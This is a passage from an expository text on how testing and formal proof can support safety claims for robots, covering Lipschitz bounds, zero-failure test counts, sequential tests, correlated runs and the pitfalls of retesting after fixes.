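For motion, developers need a different kind of knowledge, a limit on how much the result can change when the situation changes slightly. Suppose they repeat the run from the earlier table and change only the person's starting distance. The robot and the person still approach each other at 1 m/s, and the robot still starts to brake after one second. Starting the person 1 cm further away adds 1 cm to every distance in the run and leaves every speed the same. The monitor's signed score, which is positive when a run passes, can therefore change by at most 0.01.

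The developers now do five runs, with the person starting at 4.3, 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 and 5.1 m. All five pass, and the lowest score is 0.12. Every starting distance between 4.2 and 5.2 m is within 0.1 m of one of the five, so a run from there can't score below 0.02. The five tests therefore prove that the robot obeys the rule in all of the infinitely many runs that start in this range.

The same reasoning works with more inputs, such as the person's speed and the weight of the bin. Scale each input so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let the safety margin be a number that is positive when the run is safe. Suppose that somebody has proved the following limit for any two situations x and y:

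|margin(x) − margin(y)| ≤ the largest difference between x and y in any one input

In other words, the margins of two situations differ by no more than the largest difference between them in any one input, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Suppose also that every tested margin is above 0.1. Then every situation that differs from a tested one by at most 0.1 in each input has a margin above 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it is safe.

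The developers still have to place the tests so that every situation is close enough to one of them. For a single input, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough, because every number from 0 to 1 is within 0.1 of one of them. For several inputs, the developers test every combination of these five values. With three inputs, the situation (0.42, 0.77, 0.05) is closest to the tested combination (0.5, 0.7, 0.1). The differences are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, so the margin in this situation is above 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02.

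With d inputs there are 5^d combinations, and the number of inputs decides whether the method is practical:

| Inputs | Tests | Time at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 11 seconds |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 days |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | 260,000 years |

If the margins are only just above 0.1, each test covers a cube that extends 0.1 either way in every input, and filling the whole space takes at least 5^d such cubes, however the tests are arranged. Larger margins help, since a test with a margin of 0.3 covers three times the width in every input. A weaker limit on how fast the margin can change makes more tests necessary. If it can change by 2 per unit, a test with a margin of 0.1 covers half the width, and the developers need 10^d tests, or ten billion for ten inputs.

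Testers also have to prove the limit on how fast the margin can change, because they can't reliably estimate it from the same tests. Suppose two neighbouring tests, at 0.1 and 0.3, have margins of 0.15 and 0.16, which suggests a change of 0.05 per unit. The margin could still fall to −0.5 at the untested point 0.2 and then recover, a change of more than 6 per unit, without affecting either test result. Estimating the limit this way therefore has the same weakness as inferring safety from passed tests.

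In the example with five runs, the limit was easy to prove because the robot started to brake after one second, whatever the distance. A real robot would brake when it recognised a person, and then there may be no limit to prove. If the light dimmed slightly, the software might recognise the person a second later, or not at all, and the margin would drop suddenly from safe to unsafe. Software that makes many yes-or-no decisions tends to produce such jumps. The method therefore suits braking and steering much better than recognising people.

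### What a formal proof adds, and what it covers

A formal proof that a program is safe starts from the program itself rather than from recordings of what it did, so it can distinguish the flawed copy from the original. Because the copy's code contains the extra instruction, an attempt to prove the copy safe would fail, and a model checker would return a run in which someone approaches at 1.41425 m/s. Often the tool only has to determine whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state. Manganaris and colleagues call this reachability analysis.

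In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, says that formal verification of self-driving cars can cover every possible input, but that it needs very precise criteria and typically can't cope with large or poorly defined ranges of inputs. He suggests using it for limited properties of certain components, such as the part that plans the car's behaviour, where it may also find rare cases that the specification's writers hadn't thought of.

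The obstacles are greater for neural networks. Bensalem and colleagues write that verification methods already struggle with ordinary software of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Some methods check that small changes to an input don't change a network's output, which is similar to the proven limit on the margin. These methods work only if the network has few enough neurons or if only a few of its inputs can change. A camera image has a separate input for every pixel, and the grid method was already unworkable with 20 inputs.

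In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested simulated household robots that take their plans from language models. They wanted to check rules such as "the stove must eventually be turned off" on every possible course of events. They judged such full model checking often infeasible because the number of possible states grows exponentially, there is no manageable way to describe what the robot sees in logical symbols, and nobody has a usable model of how likely a language model is to give each possible answer. Instead, they recorded several runs of each task, merged them into a tree that branches where the runs diverge, and checked the rules on every branch. This finds violations, but they acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee, since the tree contains only the runs they sampled.

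They also checked the robots' written plans before any robot moved. A plan is a short list of steps, so a program can check it completely. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4, 91.2% of the plans were safe, but only 26.9% of the runs were. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 89.9% and 67.3%. The plans and the runs came from different sets of tasks, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. But a robot can still carry out a provably safe plan unsafely, because some of the hazards, such as a lighted candle too close to paper, depended on exactly where the robot put things, which the plans didn't specify.

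A proof about a simulator has the same limitation. The five runs with different starting distances proved that the robot obeys its rule between 4.2 and 5.2 m if its brakes slow it by 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second. Suppose the simulated robot brakes at that rate, but the real one is on a dusty floor and slows down only half as quickly. The real robot then needs 0.75 seconds to slow to 0.25 m/s, and would break the rule in three of the same five runs. The proof is still correct for the simulated robot, but only measurements of the real one can show how far the two differ.

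Even a proof about the robot's actual program relies on assumptions. Dijkstra began his discussion with our belief that the hardware works properly, and he noted that circuits, unlike programs, wear out. A proof for the warehouse robot would also have to assume that the scanner detects people and the wheels grip the floor. Tests can support these assumptions but can't prove them, for the same reason that 10,000 passes couldn't prove the robot safe.

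Developers can therefore hope to prove that some parts of a robot are correct, such as its brake circuit or mode logic, but not that the whole machine will always be safe among people. Bensalem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems with learned components and recommend aiming for a statistical guarantee instead.

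## How many failure-free tests support a given failure rate

Passing enough tests in a row can show that a robot rarely fails, because a robot that fails often is unlikely to pass them all. No finite number of passes can show that it never fails. If runs are independent and come from the operating mix, a robot with failure probability p passes one run with probability 1 − p and n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the warehouse robot fails once in 1,000 runs on average. Its chance of passing every test is 99% for ten tests, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 2,995.

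### The formula and the rule of three

Developers choose a limit on p and a small number α, which is the highest chance they will tolerate of accepting a robot at that limit. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. They then need enough runs to make

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number that will do:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = −2.9957/−0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so the robot has to pass 2,995 runs without a failure. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

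| Limit on p | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Time at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 41 years |

Supporting a failure-rate limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many failure-free runs. The robot's complexity doesn't change this number, because the formula contains only the limit and the confidence level.

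Doctors use the same approximation in the other direction and call it the "rule of three". If n patients have had an operation and none has suffered a certain complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can therefore claim only that the risk of death is below about 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial.

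For small n, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − α^(1/n). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this limit at 95% confidence as 13.9%, or about one in seven, after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. These trial counts are typical of research on physical robots.

### What the 95% refers to

The 5% is the chance that a robot exactly at the limit passes the whole test. Robots with other failure probabilities have other chances of passing 2,995 runs in a row:

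| True failure probability | Chance of passing all 2,995 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

Any robot whose failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, so the test has 95% confidence whatever p is. The 95% isn't the probability that a robot that has passed is within the limit.

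The lower rows show how a good robot can fail the test, a risk that the confidence level doesn't measure. A robot that fails once in 10,000 runs has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing this test, because a single failure in the 2,995 runs is enough to fail it. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The robot would have to fail only once in about 58,000 runs to bring the producer's risk down to 5% as well.

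A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned control programs in simulation, uses 90% confidence and a failure limit of 5%, which requires 45 failure-free runs. At 95% confidence, the same limit requires 59. The warehouse robot's limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,302 runs at 90% confidence, 2,995 at 95% and 4,603 at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% confidence makes it five times less likely that a robot is wrongly accepted and takes about 50% more runs, whereas making the limit five times stricter takes five times as many runs.

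### Tests that allow some failures

A test doesn't have to reject the robot at its first failure. If the developers allow up to k failures, they need n to be large enough that a robot at the limit has at most a 5% chance of k or fewer. For k = 1 the condition is

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one, which could happen in any of the n runs. Each further failure allowed adds another term. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, allowing one failure raises the number of runs from 2,995 to about 4,740:

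| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of rejecting a robot that fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 8% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 3% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 1% |

All four tests give the same protection against bad robots. The longer ones are less likely to fail a good robot, so a company that is confident in its robot may prefer to pay for the extra runs.

The developers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 runs without a failure, see one failure, and decide to continue to 4,740, hoping for no more. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first 2,995 runs without a failure, and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those runs and then passing the rest. The procedure therefore accepts 7.6% of such robots, so its confidence level is about 92%, although each test by itself would have given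 95%. *Physical AI* warns that bounds of this kind don't allow for optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop after looking at the results.

These counts apply to an unchanged robot. If the developers fix the fault behind a failure, they have a new robot, and whether the tests passed before the fix still count is a separate question.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets developers check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They set two limits on the failure rate in advance instead of one. For example, they might aim to accept a robot that fails at most once in 10,000 runs and reject one that fails at least once in 1,000, with about a 5% chance of error in each case.

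The test tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be with the bad robot than with the good one. This ratio starts at 1. A clean run is slightly less likely with the bad robot, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991. A failure is ten times more likely with the bad robot, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. The developers accept the robot when the ratio falls to 1/19 (0.05/0.95) and reject it when the ratio reaches 19.

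The ratio falls from 1 to 1/19 after 3,270 failure-free runs in a row. One failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and undoing that takes about 2,560 more runs without a failure. A robot with one failure can therefore be accepted after about 5,830 runs. A second failure within roughly the first 1,840 runs takes the ratio above 19 and ends the test. A robot that fails once in 100 runs has its second failure after 200 runs on average, so the developers quickly find out that it is very bad.

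The 3,270 clean runs are slightly more than the 2,995 of the fixed test because Wald's test also accepts some robots that have failed. A robot at the bad limit passes 3,270 runs in a row 3.8% of the time, which leaves a chance of a little over 1% that it is accepted after one or more failures.

In return, the good robot, which fails once in 10,000 runs, needs about 4,000 runs on average and has less than a 5% chance of rejection. The shortest fixed test in the table with both risks below 5% takes about 6,290 runs. If a robot's failure rate is between the two limits, the ratio can take a long time to reach either end, and the developers have to be willing to accept either verdict.

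*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar comparison for robot experiments, with stricter control of wrong acceptance. A sequential test needs about 63 trials to rule out a rate 20 percentage points worse than a reference rate, and a fixed test needs 105. To rule out a difference of one point, even the sequential test needs at least about 22,900 trials on average, several hundred times the 40 in the experiment in question. Stopping early saves perhaps a third or a half of the trials, which is far too little to make up that shortfall.

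Roboticists mostly use sequential tests to find out which of two control programs is better. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) run the new program and the old one side by side, scoring each trial from 0 to 1. They start with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that they set using only earlier trials. If the new program is no better, the evidence value doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. They can therefore stop once it reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the new program is better.

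On recorded data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Much of the saving came from giving partial credit for partly completed tasks, since a finer score distinguishes two programs sooner. That advantage doesn't carry over directly to testing a safety limit, because a robot can have the better average score and still break its safety rule more often.

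### Proving part of the mix and counting the rest

Testers can also save runs by proving part of a program correct and sampling only the rest. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), Ray and Thakkar give the example of a small program that monitors a number x. When x is below 50, as it is in 99.43% of real use, the program takes a branch that an automatic solver can prove correct in one step. The solver can't analyse the branch for larger numbers, so their tool samples inputs from that branch only. Plain sampling would reach it about once in 176 tries. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in a few such regions, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer executions than plain sampling. Its bounds on the failure rate hold whenever the tester chooses to stop.

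This works to a modest extent for the warehouse robot. In 70% of trips the aisle is empty, so the rule can't be broken and no test is necessary. To keep p below 1 in 1,000 overall, the robot may fail in at most 1 in 300 of the other trips, and showing that takes 898 failure-free runs with people in the aisle. A sample of 2,995 trips from the full mix would have included about that many runs with people anyway. The developers therefore save only the empty trips, and the saving depends on the 70% being right. Ray and Thakkar's tool also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and a known distribution of inputs. Some of a robot's software may meet those conditions, but the whole robot working in the aisle does not.

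### Bounds on the worst outcomes

So far each run has counted only as a pass or a fail, but a monitor's signed score contains more information. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows how to use it. If the developers do 2,995 simulated runs and the lowest score is 0.12, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 further runs would score below 0.12.

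The claim is wrong only if all 2,995 runs missed the worst-scoring 1 in 1,000 of all the runs the robot could make, and the chance of this is 0.999^2,995, or 5%. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so statisticians call the bound distribution-free. The calculation is the zero-failure formula with "scores below the lowest score seen" in place of "breaks the rule". The result is more useful than a count of passes because a lowest score of 0.12 shows some room to spare, while 0.001 shows almost none.

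It doesn't show how bad the worst 1 in 1,000 runs might be. The natural measure of that is the average outcome among those runs, but putting a bound on this average takes many more runs. The developers first need to know the worst possible outcome, because an extremely rare and extremely bad outcome could lower the average by any amount without ever appearing in the tests. Even then, the bound in the 2023 paper is no better than the known worst case until there are about 1.5 million runs.

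Vincent's team checked the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They set the confidence level at 80%, calculated each bound 1,000 times, using a new batch of 100 runs each time, and compared the results with the true value. The bounds were correct at least 80% of the time, consistent with the chosen confidence level.

They also point out an easy mistake in choosing between several control programs. Suppose a company tests 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one will is 64%, and the company will naturally pick a program that passed. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement to 5,989 failure-free runs for each candidate.

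All these bounds assume that the simulator matches reality exactly and that the runs are independent and drawn from the same distribution. According to the paper, neither assumption will ever be exactly true.

One response is to use physical runs and learn as much as possible from each. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, give worst-case performance bounds for robots that have learned from human demonstrations, using as few physical runs as the chosen confidence allows. Another response is to combine physical and simulated runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a few physical trials, repeat each in simulation under matching conditions, and add many more simulations. If the simulated robot succeeds 90% of the time, but the physical robot's success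 rate is five percentage points lower in the matched pairs, the corrected estimate is 85%. The method also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the small number of pairs.

In tests with robot arms handling objects, this saved 20–25% of the physical trials, but it helps much less with rare failures. If the simulated and physical runs agree in all n pairs, they could still disagree in up to 3/n of cases, by the rule of three. To show that the physical robot fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs that the simulator passes, the developers would need about 3,000 pairs, which is as many physical runs as they would need without a simulator.

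### How many miles for a self-driving car

The best-known use of the zero-failure formula is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. With each mile treated as a run, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance would be about 64 million miles.

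The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they leave no room for a single death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through them, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances for two more demanding claims, and repeated everything for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
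|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures seen) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because measuring a rate requires counting failures. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row assumes the cars really are 20% safer and gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing it. At 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. If the cars were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the fleet of 100.

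Smaller improvements are harder to detect. The third row also relies on a known, fixed human rate, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The comparison might be out of date by the time a fleet had driven far enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show by test-driving alone, before cars go on sale, that the cars cause fewer deaths. For crashes and injuries, developers could already drive the distances in the first row of the table in 2016. A larger fleet would shorten the times in the table without changing the distances. For example, 2,500 cars would drive 275 million miles in six months.

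### One failure in a billion missions

Aviation sets stricter limits than these. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion, or 10^-9, during a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to one failure in about 10 billion hours. If engineers run several copies at once and wait for the first failure, a system that just meets the requirement will on average keep them waiting for 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies:

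| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. They add that the shortest possible test, which ends at the first failure, carries large risks of both accepting an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one. By the zero-failure formula, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence.

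Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they can finish testing in 1.3 years. But a flight-control program takes in at least ten inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so testers can't speed it up much. Testers also need time to work out whether each answer was right.

Less extreme limits are more practical to test. According to Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), supporting a limit of one failure in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. His test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core would need about four hours. This works for software that answers separate requests, such as a program that decides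 whether to shut a machine down. Software that runs continuously and has a limit per hour would instead need 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

He also argues that a rough figure is worth having. When engineers can't measure a program's failure rate, they often enter an absurdly low one in their risk calculations. This makes the program look harmless, so they work on improving other parts of the system. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to correct this.

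### Finding and fixing bugs during the tests

When a program fails a test, engineers find the bug and fix it, so the program gets better during testing. They could plot how quickly it has been improving and predict the latest version's failure rate, without having to test that version for a million years. Statisticians make such predictions with reliability-growth models.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured how often each version of six programs failed as they removed the bugs one by one. In the program called A1, failures became rarer as follows:

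| Fixes so far | Average number of inputs per failure | Improvement on the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | – |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9 times |
| 3 | 384 | 41 times |
| 4 | 475 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 850 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1,306 | 1.5 times |

On a logarithmic scale, these points lie roughly on a straight line, with each fix making failures about four times rarer. Butler and Finelli extended the line to the required failure rate. A ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second has 360,000 inputs, so a limit of 10^-9 per mission means 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. The line reaches this limit once the engineers have removed 23 bugs.

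But before they can remove the 23rd bug, they have to see it cause a failure, which the line predicts will happen once in about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, the wait is 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for A1's last bug to 34 years.

Fixing bugs helps so little because the last bug removed causes failures almost as rarely as the allowed failure rate. Waiting for that bug to cause a failure takes nearly as long as testing the finished program, which was 1.14 million years for a single copy. For A1, the growth model reduces the time by a factor of about three.

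Even that generously assumes that six measurements can predict the next 17 bugs. The first two fixes in the table cut the failure probability sharply, but each of the last three cut it by less than half. At that slower pace, the engineers would have to find many more than 23 bugs. Butler and Finelli accept the straight line for the sake of argument and show that the reply still fails.

Butler and Finelli's result is less discouraging for programs that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly on a test computer. With one input a minute, a limit of 10^-9 per hour and tests at 1,000 times normal speed, the last bug in A1 takes 42 years to appear. Butler and Finelli considered this impractical. Today a company could split the tests across 1,000 computers and finish in about 15 days, but only if the software can be tested without physical hardware.

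They also considered a way to avoid testing for such low failure rates. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority, so it fails only when two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then test each version for a moderate failure rate and calculate the much lower rate for the whole system.

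The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If the three versions failed together once in 10 million hours, the engineers would probably not see it happen in a 100-year test, and they would think their system several hundred times safer than it was.

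## When many test runs count as few

The three-version system looked far safer than it was because its engineers assumed that failures were independent. The zero-failure formula is likewise valid only if test runs are independent. This means 2,995 passes support a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if each run is a separate draw from the operating mix. The robot tested must also be the one that goes into use, and the developers can't have used the runs to choose or adjust it.

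### Runs that repeat each other

Suppose a simulator always produces the same run from the same starting conditions. If developers run one scenario 3,000 times, they get either 3,000 passes or 3,000 failures, and learn no more than they would from running it once.

Most sets of tests repeat themselves less completely. Suppose the developers draw 30 warehouse floor plans at random and do 100 simulated runs on each. A plan with a blind corner may cause several failures and an open one none, so two runs on the same plan are more alike than two runs on different plans. Statisticians express this with a correlation, which is 0 if runs on the same plan are independent and 1 if they all have the same result. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

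1 + (runs per plan − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.05 this is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 3,000 runs count as about 504:

| Correlation within a plan | Effective number of runs | Limit on p if all pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

More runs on the same plans hardly help. At a correlation of 0.05, ten times as many runs on the same 30 plans would raise the effective number only from 504 to 589. If the developers instead drew a new plan for every run, the effective number would be the full 3,000.

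When no run fails, the effective number is only a rough guide. The formula describes how much a measured failure rate varies from one set of tests to the next, but a zero-failure claim depends on the chance that every run passes, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. Two robots could both fail once in 169 runs overall, with a correlation of 0.05, and the correction would give each a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. If one fails in 5.6% of runs on about one plan in nine and never fails on the others, its actual chance is about 3.5%. If the other fails every time on one plan in 3,400 and once in 178 runs everywhere else, its chance is about 1 in 20 million.

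The developers also can't measure the correlation from 3,000 passes, because without any failures they can't see whether failures cluster. They have to take the 0.05 from somewhere else, such as an earlier version that did fail, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

### What a small doubt about independence does

Runs can also depend on each other in sequence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this with two numbers. One is the failure probability p, and the other, λ, is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, passes and failures come in streaks. The chance of n passes in a row is

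(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1)

For a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs, this gives:

| λ | Chance of passing 2,995 runs in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

When λ is 1, every run has the same result as the first, so the chance stays at 99.9% no matter how many runs the developers do.

Results can come in streaks because the conditions that make a robot fail, such as low sun shining into a camera, can last from one run to the next, and because one failure can leave the software in a bad state for the next run. Salako and Zhao also point out that all the tests may be too easy, or that the check for failures may be faulty, as when a monitor relies on the same faulty scanner as the robot.

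Nobody knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let an assessor, the person who judges the system's safety, state how likely streaks are. Their method then calculates how sure the assessor can be that p is within the limit. Unlike the confidence levels used so far, this is a probability about one particular system, and it depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. Where the assessor hasn't stated a belief, the method assumes whatever is least favourable to the system.

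A very small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same two researchers consider software that has passed 100,000 runs but can't be free of faults. An assessor who is certain that the runs are independent can be 99% sure that the software fails less than once in about 21,000 runs. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 0.35% chance that results come in streaks, they can be 99% sure only that it fails less than once in ten runs.

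More passes can even make the assessor less sure. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure before testing that the software fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to know whether it fails less than once in 10,000. With a 5% chance of streaks, their formula gives the following probabilities that it does:

| Passes without a failure | Runs certainly independent | 5% chance of streaks | 5% chance of streaks, 75% chance of no faults |
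|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

The probabilities in the middle column fall because good software becomes a worse explanation for the passes as they add up. Software that fails once in 100,000 runs has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing a million independent runs. Software just over the limit has a 99.99% chance of passing them all if all its runs have the same result. In the last column, the good software has no faults, so it's certain to pass. The probability still stops at 94%, because passes alone, however many there are, can't show whether the software never fails or the tests never catch its failures.

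These worst cases take the assessor's doubt to its extreme, where every run has the same result. An assessor who can rule that out avoids the problem, so Salako and Zhao recommend looking for evidence against the pessimistic explanations. For the warehouse robot, the developers could make it speed past a person-sized dummy and check that the monitor reports a violation. A few failures during testing also help, because they show that the runs don't all have the same result. Enough later passes can then make the assessor almost certain, although each failure greatly increases the number needed.

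In the model, each run depends only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. The model therefore doesn't describe the 30 floor plans, where every run on a plan depends on the same layout.

### Choosing a controller after seeing its results

Independent runs can still mislead if developers use the results to decide which robot to test or sell. In the earlier example, a company tested 20 equally unreliable controllers on fresh runs and had a 64% chance that at least one would pass. Each test was valid, but the 95% confidence applies only to a controller chosen before the results were known.

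Retesting a controller on the same scenarios used to fix it gives even less evidence of safety. Suppose a controller fails in 9 of 2,995 simulated scenarios, and the developers adjust it until it passes all of them. If each adjustment works only for the exact walking speed in one scenario, the controller will still fail in about three of every 1,000 runs in use. The scenarios were a fair sample only for the first version, because the developers adjusted later versions to pass them.

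Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) state in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* that their guarantee holds only if the scenarios used to validate a controller were not used to design or adapt it. Their example is a simulated vertical farm that grows tomatoes. A program plans the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days before harvest, and the risk of missing a target yield must be at most 5%.

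The program designs a plan using 400 simulated crops and then tests it on 5,000 others. If too many of those miss the target, it makes the plan more cautious and tries again, for up to eight attempts in total. It can reuse the 400 design crops but needs 5,000 new test crops for every attempt. It divides the permitted chance of a wrong approval, 1 in 1,000, equally among the eight attempts.

This is the same correction as for the 20 controllers. It works even if the eight versions are very similar, because the chance of at least one wrong approval can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

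In 200 simulated trials, the program approved a plan 155 times, and none of the approved plans missed the target. By the rule of three, that supports a miss rate below about 1.9%. A simpler planner that ignored the remaining uncertainty missed the target in 119 of 191 trials. But the crops in these trials were simulated with the same mathematical model that the program used for planning, so the result is weak evidence about a farm that the model describes badly.

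Lefringhausen's team could generate as many new scenarios as they wanted. Developers with a limited number of physical runs have to save some until the design is finished. Once they have changed the robot because of a run's result, they can't also count that run towards the safety claim, and they need another run to replace it.

### Whether to restart the count after a fix

Littlewood and Wright note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) that people commonly require every known fault in safety-critical software to be removed, so a failure in testing leads to a repair. The repaired robot runs a different program, and the tests the old program passed don't show what the new one will do. A fix that makes the warehouse robot brake earlier for people in front of it might also delay its response to people at the side.

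Salako and Zhao write that when a nuclear reactor protection system fails, engineers typically take it offline, fix it and begin a new series of tests. There is even more reason to restart testing if a robot has learned its behaviour, because retraining can change how it acts in situations unrelated to the fault. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that repairs to such systems might make the failure probability go up and down with no clear improvement.

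Restarting is less cautious than it looks. The developers discard thousands of passes, but they also discard the failure, which is evidence that the program had at least one fault and may have others. Suppose the robot fails slightly more than once in 1,000 runs and none of the fixes makes any difference. It has an almost 5% chance of passing each new test of 2,995 runs, so it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one in 20 attempts, as with the 20 controllers. If the developers keep restarting, the robot will eventually pass, after about 19,000 runs on average, or about three months at 200 trips a day. It will be no better than when it failed the first test.

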